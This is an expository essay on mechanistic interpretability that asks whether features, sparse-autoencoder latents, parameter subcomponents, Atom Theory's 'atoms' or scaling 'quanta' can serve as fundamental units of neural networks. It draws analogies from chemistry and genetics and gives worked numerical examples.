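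The cell sets a looser standard for a fundamental unit than the atom does. Cells have parts of their own, they divide as an organism grows, and nobody can predict an animal from a count of its cells, yet biologists learned a great deal by studying them. Simon and colleagues accept the comparison, describing mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own programme as its physics. But a direction in a list of activations has no visible edge, unlike a cell, which usually has a membrane that lets observers with microscopes agree on where it ends.

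Genes had no visible boundaries either. In 1866 Gregor Mendel inferred from the ratios of traits among the offspring of pea plants that the plants pass on discrete factors. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what a gene was. Later geneticists treated it as a place on a chromosome, then as whatever specifies one enzyme, then as a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. In 1977 biologists found genes whose coding parts are separated by stretches that the cell cuts out. Many of these genes yield several proteins, depending on which parts the cell joins. Geneticists kept making good predictions while the definition changed, because breeding experiments let them check whether two laboratories had found the same gene. Features could likewise be useful long before anyone defines them properly, provided that different researchers can find the same ones.

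### Why single neurons failed

The simplest version of the claim, that each artificial neuron represents one feature, fails even in InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron isn't detecting something that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to disentangle 25 possible connections between meanings from a single weight.

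Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction and adding the products, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the layer ignores negative results, it correctly detects only A. With A and B both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and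 −1, so it still detects the right features, but at half their strength. With all three present, the activations cancel to zero, and the layer cannot distinguish this case from an input with none of the features.

Superposition therefore works when few features are present at once, which researchers call sparsity. Larger layers can also hold far more features in superposition, because a layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

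### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and there are more of them than neurons, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its encoder and decoder as

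$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** is the list of activations at one point in the network. The encoder turns it into **f**, a list with one strength for each item in the dictionary. Researchers call these items latents. The function σ sets negative strengths to zero, so most latents are off for any given input. Each column of the decoder matrix holds the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies every active latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The two **b** terms are constant offsets.

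Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S for using too many latents, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and using fewer latents. Some versions add the third term to reactivate latents that have stopped responding to any input. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input.

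Without the sparsity penalty, countless dictionaries would reconstruct the activations perfectly, and none of them would be informative. The penalty steers the SAE toward dictionaries that give short descriptions. The loss doesn't measure whether the original network uses the same items, so treating the shortest description as the true one is an assumption.

### Looking for canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested that assumption. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features.

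They compared ten dictionaries. Eight came from the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and ranged from 768 latents to 98,304. The other two came from Google's Gemma 2 2B and had 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In the GPT-2 series, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, and was still falling at the last doubling. The average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 in the GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents.

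A bigger dictionary might do better because it contains new features or because it splits the old ones into more specific ones. To distinguish these explanations, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another, a technique they call stitching. Latents can be moved this way because an SAE's output is a sum of their contributions. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

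The researchers added latents from the 1,536-item dictionary to the 768-item one. Those with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already there, which they call novel latents, tended to reduce the error. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete, not just coarse. They found more novel latents each time they doubled the dictionary size, up to 12,288.

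Adding latents above the threshold usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. These latents, called reconstruction latents, had to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller dictionary, a known phenomenon called feature splitting. Others resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Stitching gave similar results in Gemma, with a threshold of 0.4.

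### Colours, shapes and Einstein

The sparsity penalty in the loss favours merging separate features into one latent. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), each as its own direction. A dictionary of six latents reconstructs any coloured shape with two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the dictionary of nine has the lower penalty.

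If the penalty counts active latents, it is 2λ per input for the six-item dictionary and λ for the nine-item dictionary. If it adds up strengths instead, and each latent's direction has length 1, "blue" and "square" at full strength total 2. When their directions are at right angles, their sum has length √2, so the single latent "blue square" has a strength of about 1.41. The combined dictionary has the lower penalty in both cases, but it needs enough latents, which a larger SAE has. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combined dictionary would need 100 latents, compared with 20 for separate colours and shapes.

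Chemists needed a second kind of measurement to choose between HO and H2O. Reconstruction error cannot help us choose between the two dictionaries, because we assumed it is zero for both.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training SAEs, which they call meta-SAEs, on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 latents in a large GPT-2 dictionary. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E, and a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R.

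The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries contain compounds of the items in small ones. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing.

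These experiments are good evidence that the larger latents are not atomic, but much weaker evidence that the meta-latents are. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition left out much of what distinguishes the latents from one another. For example, "German", "scientist" and "famous" would also describe Max Planck. Researchers also train meta-SAEs to use few meta-latents, so the meta-latents may themselves be compounds.

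Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. In one test, they used a single latent to predict a label, such as whether an Amazon review was favourable. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. Choosing a dictionary size to suit the task treats latents as units of analysis. That is a sensible way to use the tool, but it gives up Olah and colleagues' original claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

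### Same data, different features

Even when the dictionary size is fixed, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary, they shared 30 per cent.

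The share of an SAE's latents that appeared in no other run fell only slowly as runs were added, and was still about 35 per cent with nine seeds on the smaller model. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

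The type of SAE makes a large difference to how many latents two dictionaries share. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 per cent of latents when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, all trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with a penalty than with TopK. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares the types directly on one layer of GPT-2, using SAEs with 16,384 latents each. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

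| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable of the three reconstructs the activations least well, so a researcher can't simply treat the stable dictionary as the right one. Longer training doesn't remove the instability either. With TopK, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

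Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs for their main experiment, and removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatically written explanations of the latents could still score highly. Since a plausible description is the usual reason for taking a latent seriously, this result is a warning about the whole method.

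The unstable latents seldom reappear individually across runs, but the region of activation space they span does, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Different runs nearly always recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that unstable latents in real models may not all arise this way. Where they do, different runs recover the same plane or larger subspace, and there may be no fact about which directions in it are the features.

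Results outside language are similar. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for networks that process molecules and found an average similarity of 0.94 in the first layer. In deeper layers the average was still about 0.90, but only 55 to 65 per cent of features passed the stricter test for recovery. In networks that solve physical equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) found a mean similarity of only about 0.35 between dictionaries from different seeds.

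Mathematicians know conditions under which a sparse description is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives one based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. If the spark is more than 2m, an input has at most one exact description that uses m latents or fewer. The three directions A, B and C above have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three lie in one plane, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is present at a time. The condition also takes the dictionary as given. Recovering the right dictionary requires strong assumptions about the data, and proponents of Atom Theory, a separate proposal for language models, try to supply conditions of this kind.

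### Decomposing parameters instead

Another response is to look for the parts in the network's parameters instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a search for components that add up to the original parameters and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any given input. One hope was that this would prevent feature splitting.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

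$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{U}_c \mathbf{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, **V**, and outputs that amount along another direction, **U**. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A helper network estimates which pieces are necessary for each word of the input. Training then switches the unnecessary pieces off, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. It tries random combinations and ones that an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible.

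This last requirement is a reason to prefer the six basic items to the nine combined ones. Suppose the decomposition had separate pieces for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". On a blue square, it would mark only the first as necessary. But the other two also respond to blue, and the procedure may leave them on because they count as unnecessary. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction, so the decomposition would fail its own test.

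The results fit this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents over an eightfold range, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, the number of dictionary elements in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The subcomponents also did not always follow the network's built-in divisions. Language models contain attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, and researchers had usually treated a head as the unit of analysis. In the small model, one pair of subcomponents accounted for attention to recent words across several heads. Removing that pair's contribution destroyed the effect in every head that had clearly shown it.

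One reason for caution is that the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the necessary pieces were switched on, a level the original model had passed after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition held up moderately well when an optimiser searched for damaging combinations for 20 steps, but it broke down at 160, although the researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The number of pieces also depends on how being in use is defined, and another criterion gave 9,972 for the main decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that treating such pieces as the network's true mechanisms assumes that a realistic network has true mechanisms.

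*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes parameter decompositions as nonunique unless something constrains them. The paper constrains them by tying each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, and demonstrates this on Qwen-3-8B. This may considerably narrow the choice of decomposition. But if the activation features themselves depend on the random seed, a decomposition tied to them could depend on it too.

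### Features and the four tests

Latents do badly on the test of staying whole. "Einstein" is one latent in a large dictionary and several in a small one. The dictionary is the instrument and not part of the network, so a defender could reply that nothing in the network has broken apart. But depending on the instrument is an even worse failing in a fundamental unit, since chemists got the same oxygen whichever apparatus they used. The fair test would be to follow a feature through changes to the network itself, such as further training. These experiments mostly hold the network fixed and vary the dictionary.

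Some features recur across systems. The curve detectors of image networks are the best example, and about half the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run. The second result is weaker evidence, because all 96 SAEs were trained on activations from the same network. For features to be fundamental in the way that oxygen is, the same in water and in carbon dioxide, they would have to recur across networks that different people trained on different data.

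SAEs fail most clearly at counting features. The designer chooses how many latents an SAE has, and SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small produced readable dictionaries of both 768 and 98,304 latents. Latents are also active to varying degrees, unlike the quanta in one theory of scaling laws, which a model either has or lacks. Parameter decomposition comes closer to a countable unit, since its count settled at 6,500 to 7,000, a range the researchers had not chosen. But nobody has yet confirmed this count by an independent method, as chemists did with atomic weights.

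Latents combine by addition, which reconstructs activations fairly well. This is a much poorer rule than chemists have, because it does not cover arrangement. A picture of a blue square beside a red circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a red square beside a blue circle. If a network's activations were only the sum of its colour and shape features, the two pictures would produce identical activations and the network could not tell them apart. A network that can tell them apart must represent which colour belongs to which shape, and a list of latents and their strengths does not explain how. Researchers study circuits to try to find the missing rules, and Bushnaq and colleagues used their subcomponents to edit by hand how their model predicts words about emotion. So far researchers have worked out such rules only for particular behaviours, one at a time, and have no equivalent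 of the chemist's 2n + 2, which holds across a series of cases.

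## An atom theory of language models

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences make the most literal attempt to give language models an atom. They argue that features are the wrong unit because they split and merge when the dictionary changes. Their Atom Theory offers a formal definition of the right unit, two scores for judging candidates and a theorem about how to find it. They report that candidates found in three models score almost perfectly. Much of the theory's mathematics comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from a few measurements when most of its components are zero.

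### Angles between activations

Hu and colleagues gave the names of 128 people, places and other things to 14 language models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, and measured the angle between every pair of activations in a layer. The typical angle was far from 90 degrees in every family because the activations lean towards one shared direction, an effect the researchers call a representation shift. If the activations for unrelated things pointed in random directions, almost all the angles would be close to 90 degrees, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

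They argue that such angles depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Because a network multiplies its activations by matrices of weights, an engineer could stretch the activations with any invertible matrix and undo the stretching in the next step without changing the network's outputs. The angles between activations would change, so we can't learn much from them about what the network does.

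An inner product is the rule for multiplying two directions that determines the angle between them. The ordinary rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the products. Hu and colleagues replace it with what they call the atomic inner product:

$$\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v} \rangle_{\tilde S} = \mathbf{u}^{\top} \tilde S\, \mathbf{v}, \qquad \tilde S = (DD^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of D are the atoms. When there are as many atoms as dimensions, this rule makes the atoms exactly perpendicular. The atoms are unknown at this stage, so the researchers estimate S̃ as the inverse of the average of **kk**ᵀ, where **k** is an activation. They use 100,000 activations per layer from Wikipedia text.

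For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and produces only the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often. The ordinary angle between them is about 11 degrees, because both lie close to the first axis. The average of **kk**ᵀ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the new rule divides the product of the first coordinates by 100 and leaves the product of the second coordinates unchanged. The inner product is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees.

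The correction brought the typical angle back to about 90 degrees in all the models. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that they have captured the true geometry, but it is weak evidence because the correction is a form of whitening, which makes independent samples nearly perpendicular in almost any high-dimensional data, whether or not the data is made of atoms. The result does show that a correction estimated from Wikipedia text also works for a list of names.

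### The definition and the two scores

Hu and colleagues define atoms relative to a collection of activations. A set of directions is the atom set of that collection if three conditions hold. Each activation **m** is a sum of atoms multiplied by strengths **δ**, at most K of the strengths are non-zero, and no two atoms overlap by more than a small amount ε:

$$\mathbf{m}_i = D\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \qquad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|_0 \le K, \qquad |\langle \mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j \rangle_{\tilde S}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

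The definition does not fix K or ε, and it does not refer to meaning. It is also somewhat circular, because the inner product depends on the atoms it is used to test. If there are as many linearly independent directions as dimensions, they are always exactly perpendicular under the inner product built from them. The third condition therefore restricts the choice of atoms only when atoms outnumber dimensions, which is the case the researchers care about.

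Their first score, faithfulness, is the share of the variation in the activations that the atoms reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{m}_i - \hat{\mathbf{m}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{m}_i - \bar{\mathbf{m}}\|^2}$$

Here m̂ is the reconstruction and m̄ is the average activation. If three activations of a single neuron are 2, 4 and 6, their squared distances from the average add up to 8. Reconstructions of 2, 4 and 5 have a squared error of 1, so R² is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 per cent.

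The second score, stability, starts from a known theorem. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two atoms. If μ is less than 1/(2K − 1), an activation made from K or fewer atoms cannot also be made from a different choice of K or fewer. In the earlier superposition example, the three directions at 120 degrees from one another overlap by 0.5. That is below the limit of 1 for K = 1 but above the limit of 1/3 for K = 2, so the theorem, like the spark condition, guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active at a time.

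A single pair of similar atoms can break this condition for a whole dictionary. Hu and colleagues therefore ask how much of the dictionary comes close to meeting it:

$$q^* = \sup\left\{ q \;\middle|\; \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1} \right\}$$

A share q of the activations use K_q atoms or fewer, and a share q of the pairs overlap by μ_q or less. Suppose 90 per cent of activations use five atoms or fewer, and 90 per cent of pairs overlap by 0.08 or less. The limit on overlap is then 1/9, about 0.11, so the condition holds at 90 per cent. If 99 per cent of activations use eight atoms or fewer and 99 per cent of pairs overlap by 0.10 or less, the limit is 1/15, about 0.07, and the condition fails. The stability score is therefore between 90 and 99 per cent.

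Stability in Atom Theory concerns only how distinguishable the atoms in one dictionary are. The 2025 paper reports no comparison of dictionaries from different random seeds, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability across seeds.

### What the identifiability theorem proves

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about threshold-activated SAEs, in which a latent switches on only if its signal exceeds a threshold. The theorem assumes that atoms exist and that the activations are exact sums of at most K of them, with strengths between δ_min and δ_max. If

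$$\delta_{\min} > \epsilon\,(2K-1)\,\delta_{\max}$$

then some threshold separates the atoms that are present from those that are not.

The proof compares signal with interference. Suppose K is 3, overlaps are at most 0.05 and strengths run from 1 to 2. An absent atom receives stray signal from up to three others, for a total of at most 3 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.3. A present atom has a strength of at least 1 and loses at most 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 to the other two, so its signal is at least 0.8. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 therefore separates present atoms from absent ones. Standard ReLU SAEs have no such threshold and let the stray signal through. If overlaps can reach 0.1, both limits become 0.6, and no threshold is guaranteed to separate the two.

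Gemma2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionaries for it held about 37,000 atoms. With that many directions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.02 or more. When nine atoms are present, the theorem requires the largest strength to be less than three times the smallest, even in the best case. The interference also distorts the strengths of the atoms that pass the threshold. Hu and colleagues argue that these errors average out to zero, which requires the overlaps to behave like random numbers.

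A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that a suitable SAE exists. It does not show that training will find it or that only one dictionary is suitable. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the dictionary of six separate colours and shapes has perpendicular directions and meets every condition with K = 2. The dictionary of nine combinations has overlapping directions, since "blue square" and "blue circle" share a component, but with K = 1 any overlap below 1 is small enough. If all the strengths are equal, the theorem applies to both dictionaries, and both get perfect scores for faithfulness and stability. Atom Theory therefore does not determine which of them contains the atoms.

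### Nearly perfect scores

For the main experiment, the researchers used about 20,000 names from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They gave each name to a model, recorded the activations at its last token and trained a separate SAE for every layer. The table gives averages over layers, and the figures for neurons and features are also averages over the three models.

| Unit | Faithfulness (R²) | Stability (q*) |
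|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from public SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms, Gemma2-2B | 99.92% | 99.74% |
| Atoms, Gemma2-9B | 99.93% | 99.87% |
| Atoms, Llama3.1-8B | 99.85% | 99.95% |

Neurons are perfectly faithful because the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. Their stability is low, probably because nearly all of them are slightly active on every input, which makes K very large.

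The comparison with features is uneven because the public SAEs, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, learned from ordinary text, while the atoms came from SAEs trained on the same names used for scoring. Hu and colleagues write that they did not intend the comparison to show that their SAEs perform better. The ordinary ReLU SAEs they trained for nine layers of Gemma2-2B are a fairer comparison. These reached 91 to 97 per cent faithfulness and 42 to 83 per cent stability, so the threshold helps.

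The high scores also depended on the size of the dictionary. On the first layer of Gemma2-2B, the researchers varied the number of activations and the number of latents in steps of 9,216. Faithfulness was high only when the dictionary exceeded a critical size that depended on the amount of data. Their explanation is that more data contains more atoms, so finding them takes a larger dictionary.

### More atoms than data

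The dictionaries for Gemma2-2B had nearly twice as many latents as there were names, so a dictionary of that size could hold a separate atom for each name, equal to that name's activation. Each activation would then be exactly one atom, and faithfulness would be 100 per cent. Stability would also be 100 per cent, because with K = 1 any two atoms that point in different directions are distinguishable. A lookup table can therefore fully meet the two criteria that define an ideal atom while revealing nothing about the structure of the model.

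The SAEs did not learn a pure lookup table. In a comparison of training data, activations used between eight and ten atoms on average, and many atoms respond to related names. One in Gemma2-9B responds to Honolulu, Mauna Kea, Aloha Stadium and two former mayors of Honolulu. But in Gemma2-2B, one of the atoms for Beijing also responds to Cadbury, and another also responds to an Irish sports club. These pairings look more like by-products of fitting individual names than elements of meaning. Testing the SAEs on names left out of training would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the 2025 paper describes no such test.

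Hu and colleagues checked whether each atom has a single meaning. They asked GPT-5.2 to find the largest group of related names among those that activate an atom, and scored the atom by the share of its names that fell in that group. Atoms scored higher than neurons and features. However, this method favours atoms that respond to very few names, because an atom with one name always gets a perfect score and an atom with two scores at least one half.

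The group's next paper, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the charge of memorisation. It uses an SAE whose latents can have negative as well as positive strengths. With about 220,000 latents for 300,000 activations in each layer, the SAE reached 95 to 97 per cent faithfulness and more than 98 per cent stability on four language models. In a separate experiment on about 123,000 entries from HowNet, a database of word meanings, the researchers chose the most compact dictionaries that scored above 99 per cent on both measures. These had 143,000 to 147,000 latents, again more than the number of entries.

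The same paper contains evidence that stability mainly measures how few atoms are active. Cutting the number of active latents in a TopK SAE for Gemma2-2B from 50 to 20 raised stability from 39 to 85 per cent but lowered faithfulness from 89 to 80 per cent. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have stability scores of about 37 per cent with 50 active and 78 per cent with 20. So a high stability score is impressive only if faithfulness is also high, and a large enough dictionary can achieve both.

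A defender of Atom Theory could reply that chemists also found more elements as they examined more substances, going from Dalton's twenty to Mendeleev's 63. But the number of known compounds soon far exceeded the number of elements, which is why the list of elements was useful. Atoms could be tested in the same way by continuing to add names to the data and seeing whether the required dictionary stops growing. If it keeps growing in proportion to the data, the atoms are closer to a record of the inputs than to a set of elements. A dictionary with more atoms than data points is therefore an objection to the theory, though dependence on data alone is not.

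### Recurrence and combination

The atoms of one model would have to turn up in others to recur as chemical atoms do. Hu and colleagues have shown that their method can break activations into sparse sums of atoms in several models, including two that generate images. But they trained a new dictionary for every layer of every model and did not match atoms across dictionaries, so they have not shown that the same atoms recur.

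The HowNet experiment comes closest to testing how atoms combine. The linguists who compiled HowNet described words using basic units of meaning called sememes, such as "district" or "morning". Hu and colleagues looked for atoms whose active entries matched the words under each of 2,135 sememes. They measured the match with a score called F1, which is 1 for a perfect match. Only about 1 per cent of sememes corresponded to a single atom. In Gemma2-2B, the best single atom had an average F1 of 0.31. When a search kept adding whichever atom improved the match, the average rose to 0.81, using an average of 62 atoms per sememe.

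Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. But their search selected each combination to fit a known list of words, from dictionaries with 3.8 million latents in total across the model's layers. Fitting a known list is much easier than predicting an unknown combination, as chemists did with their series of hydrocarbons. The combinations also vary between models. The search used 49 atoms for "district" in Gemma2-2B, 28 in Gemma2-9B and 50 in Llama3.1-8B. The faithfulness and stability scores concern only activations and the directions that reconstruct them, so they do not measure whether the atoms predict a model's behaviour.

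Both papers on the theory come from the same group. The 2025 paper passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the group has published its code. No independent replication or critique seems to have appeared among preprints.

### Atomic interpretable units

A second proposal, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), uses "atomic" in a more modest sense. It takes the purpose of a dictionary to be letting people explain which parts of a computation led to an output. An atomic interpretable unit is an item that such an explanation does not break down further. It is a unit of analysis, and what counts as atomic depends on how detailed an explanation the researcher wants.

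Ideally, units and concepts would match one to one. Zhang and Wang derive four criteria from this ideal: no duplicate units, no missing concepts, one meaning per unit and no unused units. They add a fifth, that only a few units should be active on each input, because people can't easily follow an explanation with a thousand terms. Atom Theory has rough counterparts to three of these criteria. Its limit on overlap is meant to exclude duplicates, faithfulness measures how much is missing, and K caps the number of active atoms. Its definition does not require an atom to have only one meaning or to be in use.

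Zhang and Wang mainly object that earlier tests give every feature equal weight, although a few features account for much of the activity. In the SAEs they examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically contributed 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. They call a feature's share of the activation its dominance. If three active features have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

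They also found a flaw in the usual test of whether a feature has a single meaning, in which one language model describes the feature and another uses the description to predict when it fires. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but only once in 10,000 tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. The incomplete description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the second model correctly predicts that the feature won't fire anywhere in the sample.

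In the proposed replacement test, a judge sees three inputs on which the feature has low, medium and high activation, and ranks them using only the feature's description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. In a controlled test with 80 artificial features, this method scored the correct description above one with the high and medium levels swapped for all 80. Simpler tests of whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

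Zhang and Wang applied the method to more than 600 SAEs. The judge ranked all three inputs correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. This small difference runs against the hope that the most dominant features are the clearest. It was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs, the type that Hu and colleagues first used to find atoms, but Zhang and Wang suggest that the JumpReLU SAEs they tested may have had too many active features for the effect to show.

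The evidence on duplicates is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the typical SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Some duplicates split one function between them. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They fired together only 7 times, out of 316 firings for the first and 57 for the second. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active raised the probability of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount. A count of features would include both, although their effects on the output are nearly the same.

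Such duplicates would barely change the stability score in Atom Theory, because it counts all pairs of atoms equally. A dictionary of 37,000 atoms has about 680 million pairs. If every atom had one near-duplicate, only about 18,000 of those pairs would be affected, and the score would fall by less than 0.003 of a percentage point.

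## Discrete skills as an explanation of scaling laws

Researchers look for features and for the atoms of Atom Theory by decomposing a network's activations. They can also start from the loss and work out what kind of parts would make it fall so regularly as models grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a single fact or a small algorithm. The paper calls these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts.

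"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tries to explain how a model's average loss can fall smoothly with size even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. If a model gains each discrete skill, or quantum, all at once, and there are very many quanta, the small jumps could average out to a smooth curve.

### The derivation

The theory has three hypotheses. The first is that a prediction problem such as language breaks down into a list of quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that the model's performance depends only on which ones it has. The second is that well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first, so a large model has everything a small one has and some more. The third is that the frequencies with which predictions call on the quanta follow a power law:

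$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here p_k is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs the kth most used quantum. The number ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the n most used quanta then has an average loss of

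$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

The sum is the share of predictions that need a quantum the model hasn't learned. The last step replaces the sum with the area under the curve k^−(α+1) beyond n, which is n^−α/α. The part of the loss that learning can remove therefore falls as n^−α.

With α = 1, for example, p_k is about 0.61/k². The most used quantum is needed for 61 per cent of predictions and the second for 15 per cent. A model with the ten most used quanta lacks the right one for about 5.8 per cent of predictions, and a model with the first hundred lacks it for about 0.60 per cent, so having ten times as many quanta cuts the error to about a tenth.

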